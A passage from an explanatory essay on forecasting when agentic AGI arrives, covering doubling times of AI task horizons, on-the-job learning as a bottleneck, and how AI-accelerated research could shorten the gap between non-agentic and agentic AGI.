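The 30-month lag from one hour to one month assumes, for convenience, a constant doubling time, but small changes from one doubling to the next add up. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the lag falls to about 22 months. If each takes 10% more time, the lag rises to about 41 months.

If each doubling time is 10% shorter than the last, infinitely many doublings take only 40 months altogether, so the formula gives an infinite horizon at that point, though agents wouldn't suddenly be able to do any project, however long. But people don't need separate skills for a three-month project and a six-month one, so an agent might reach a level at which the length of a task hardly matters. This is one reason Lifland and colleagues allow for faster than exponential growth.

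There are also reasons to expect slower growth. Companies may run out of easily graded tasks, and each long example takes more computation. METR's measurements can't yet show which effect is stronger, because they become unreliable above 16 hours.

### Is the length of tasks the only obstacle?

An agent also has to learn on the job, work with people and judge results that nobody can check automatically. If several of these abilities are necessary, the date depends on whichever is ready last. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three missing abilities a 50% chance of being ready by 2029. If the abilities are independent, the chance that all three are ready is 12.5%. The real chance is probably higher, since the same advance in memory could help with all of them, but it can't be more than 50%.

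A forecast based on time horizons alone may therefore give too early a date. But poor judgement would also delay a non-agentic AGI that had to answer every question as well as an expert, so it wouldn't widen the gap between the two dates much.

An agent needs to learn on the job more than an adviser does. An adviser could begin each consultation with a full set of documents, whereas an agent running an exhibition would have to keep learning for six months. If learning on the job turns out to be the slowest ability to develop, as Cotra's remarks in 2026 suggest it might, requiring an agent will add more time to the forecast.

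### Could AI shorten the lag by speeding up research?

The calculations so far assume a constant pace of research. If AI speeds up research, requiring an agent adds less time to the forecast. Suppose that, without this speedup, non-agentic AGI would arrive in 12 months and agentic AGI in 30, a gap of 18 months. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast throughout, they would arrive in about 7 and 18 months, a gap of about 11.

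Time horizons may have grown quickly in recent years partly because AI was already helping. A forecaster who starts from a recent four-month doubling time should therefore add only further speed-up, to avoid counting the same speed-up twice.

The effect could be much larger if it compounds, because better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. According to Alexander, when Davidson added this feedback to Cotra's model in 2023, the median moved from 2053 to 2043. A non-agentic AGI could start the process by suggesting experiments and finding mistakes in code, but people would still have to run the experiments. Automated researchers could do all of the research, which is why the AI Futures Project expects progress to accelerate sharply after its first milestones.

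Computing power also limits the feedback. Researchers who think of experiments twice as fast still need machines to run them on, so progress doesn't become twice as fast. Lifland and colleagues therefore consider a 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress much more significant than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

Agents for long projects may benefit least from AI that does research, because some of their training could depend on events outside the computer. Cotra thought that a model trained on examples lasting years would have to run much faster than real time and interact with people for only a tiny part of its training. Developers would still have to test such an agent on a real exhibition, which takes six months no matter how quickly AI can do research.
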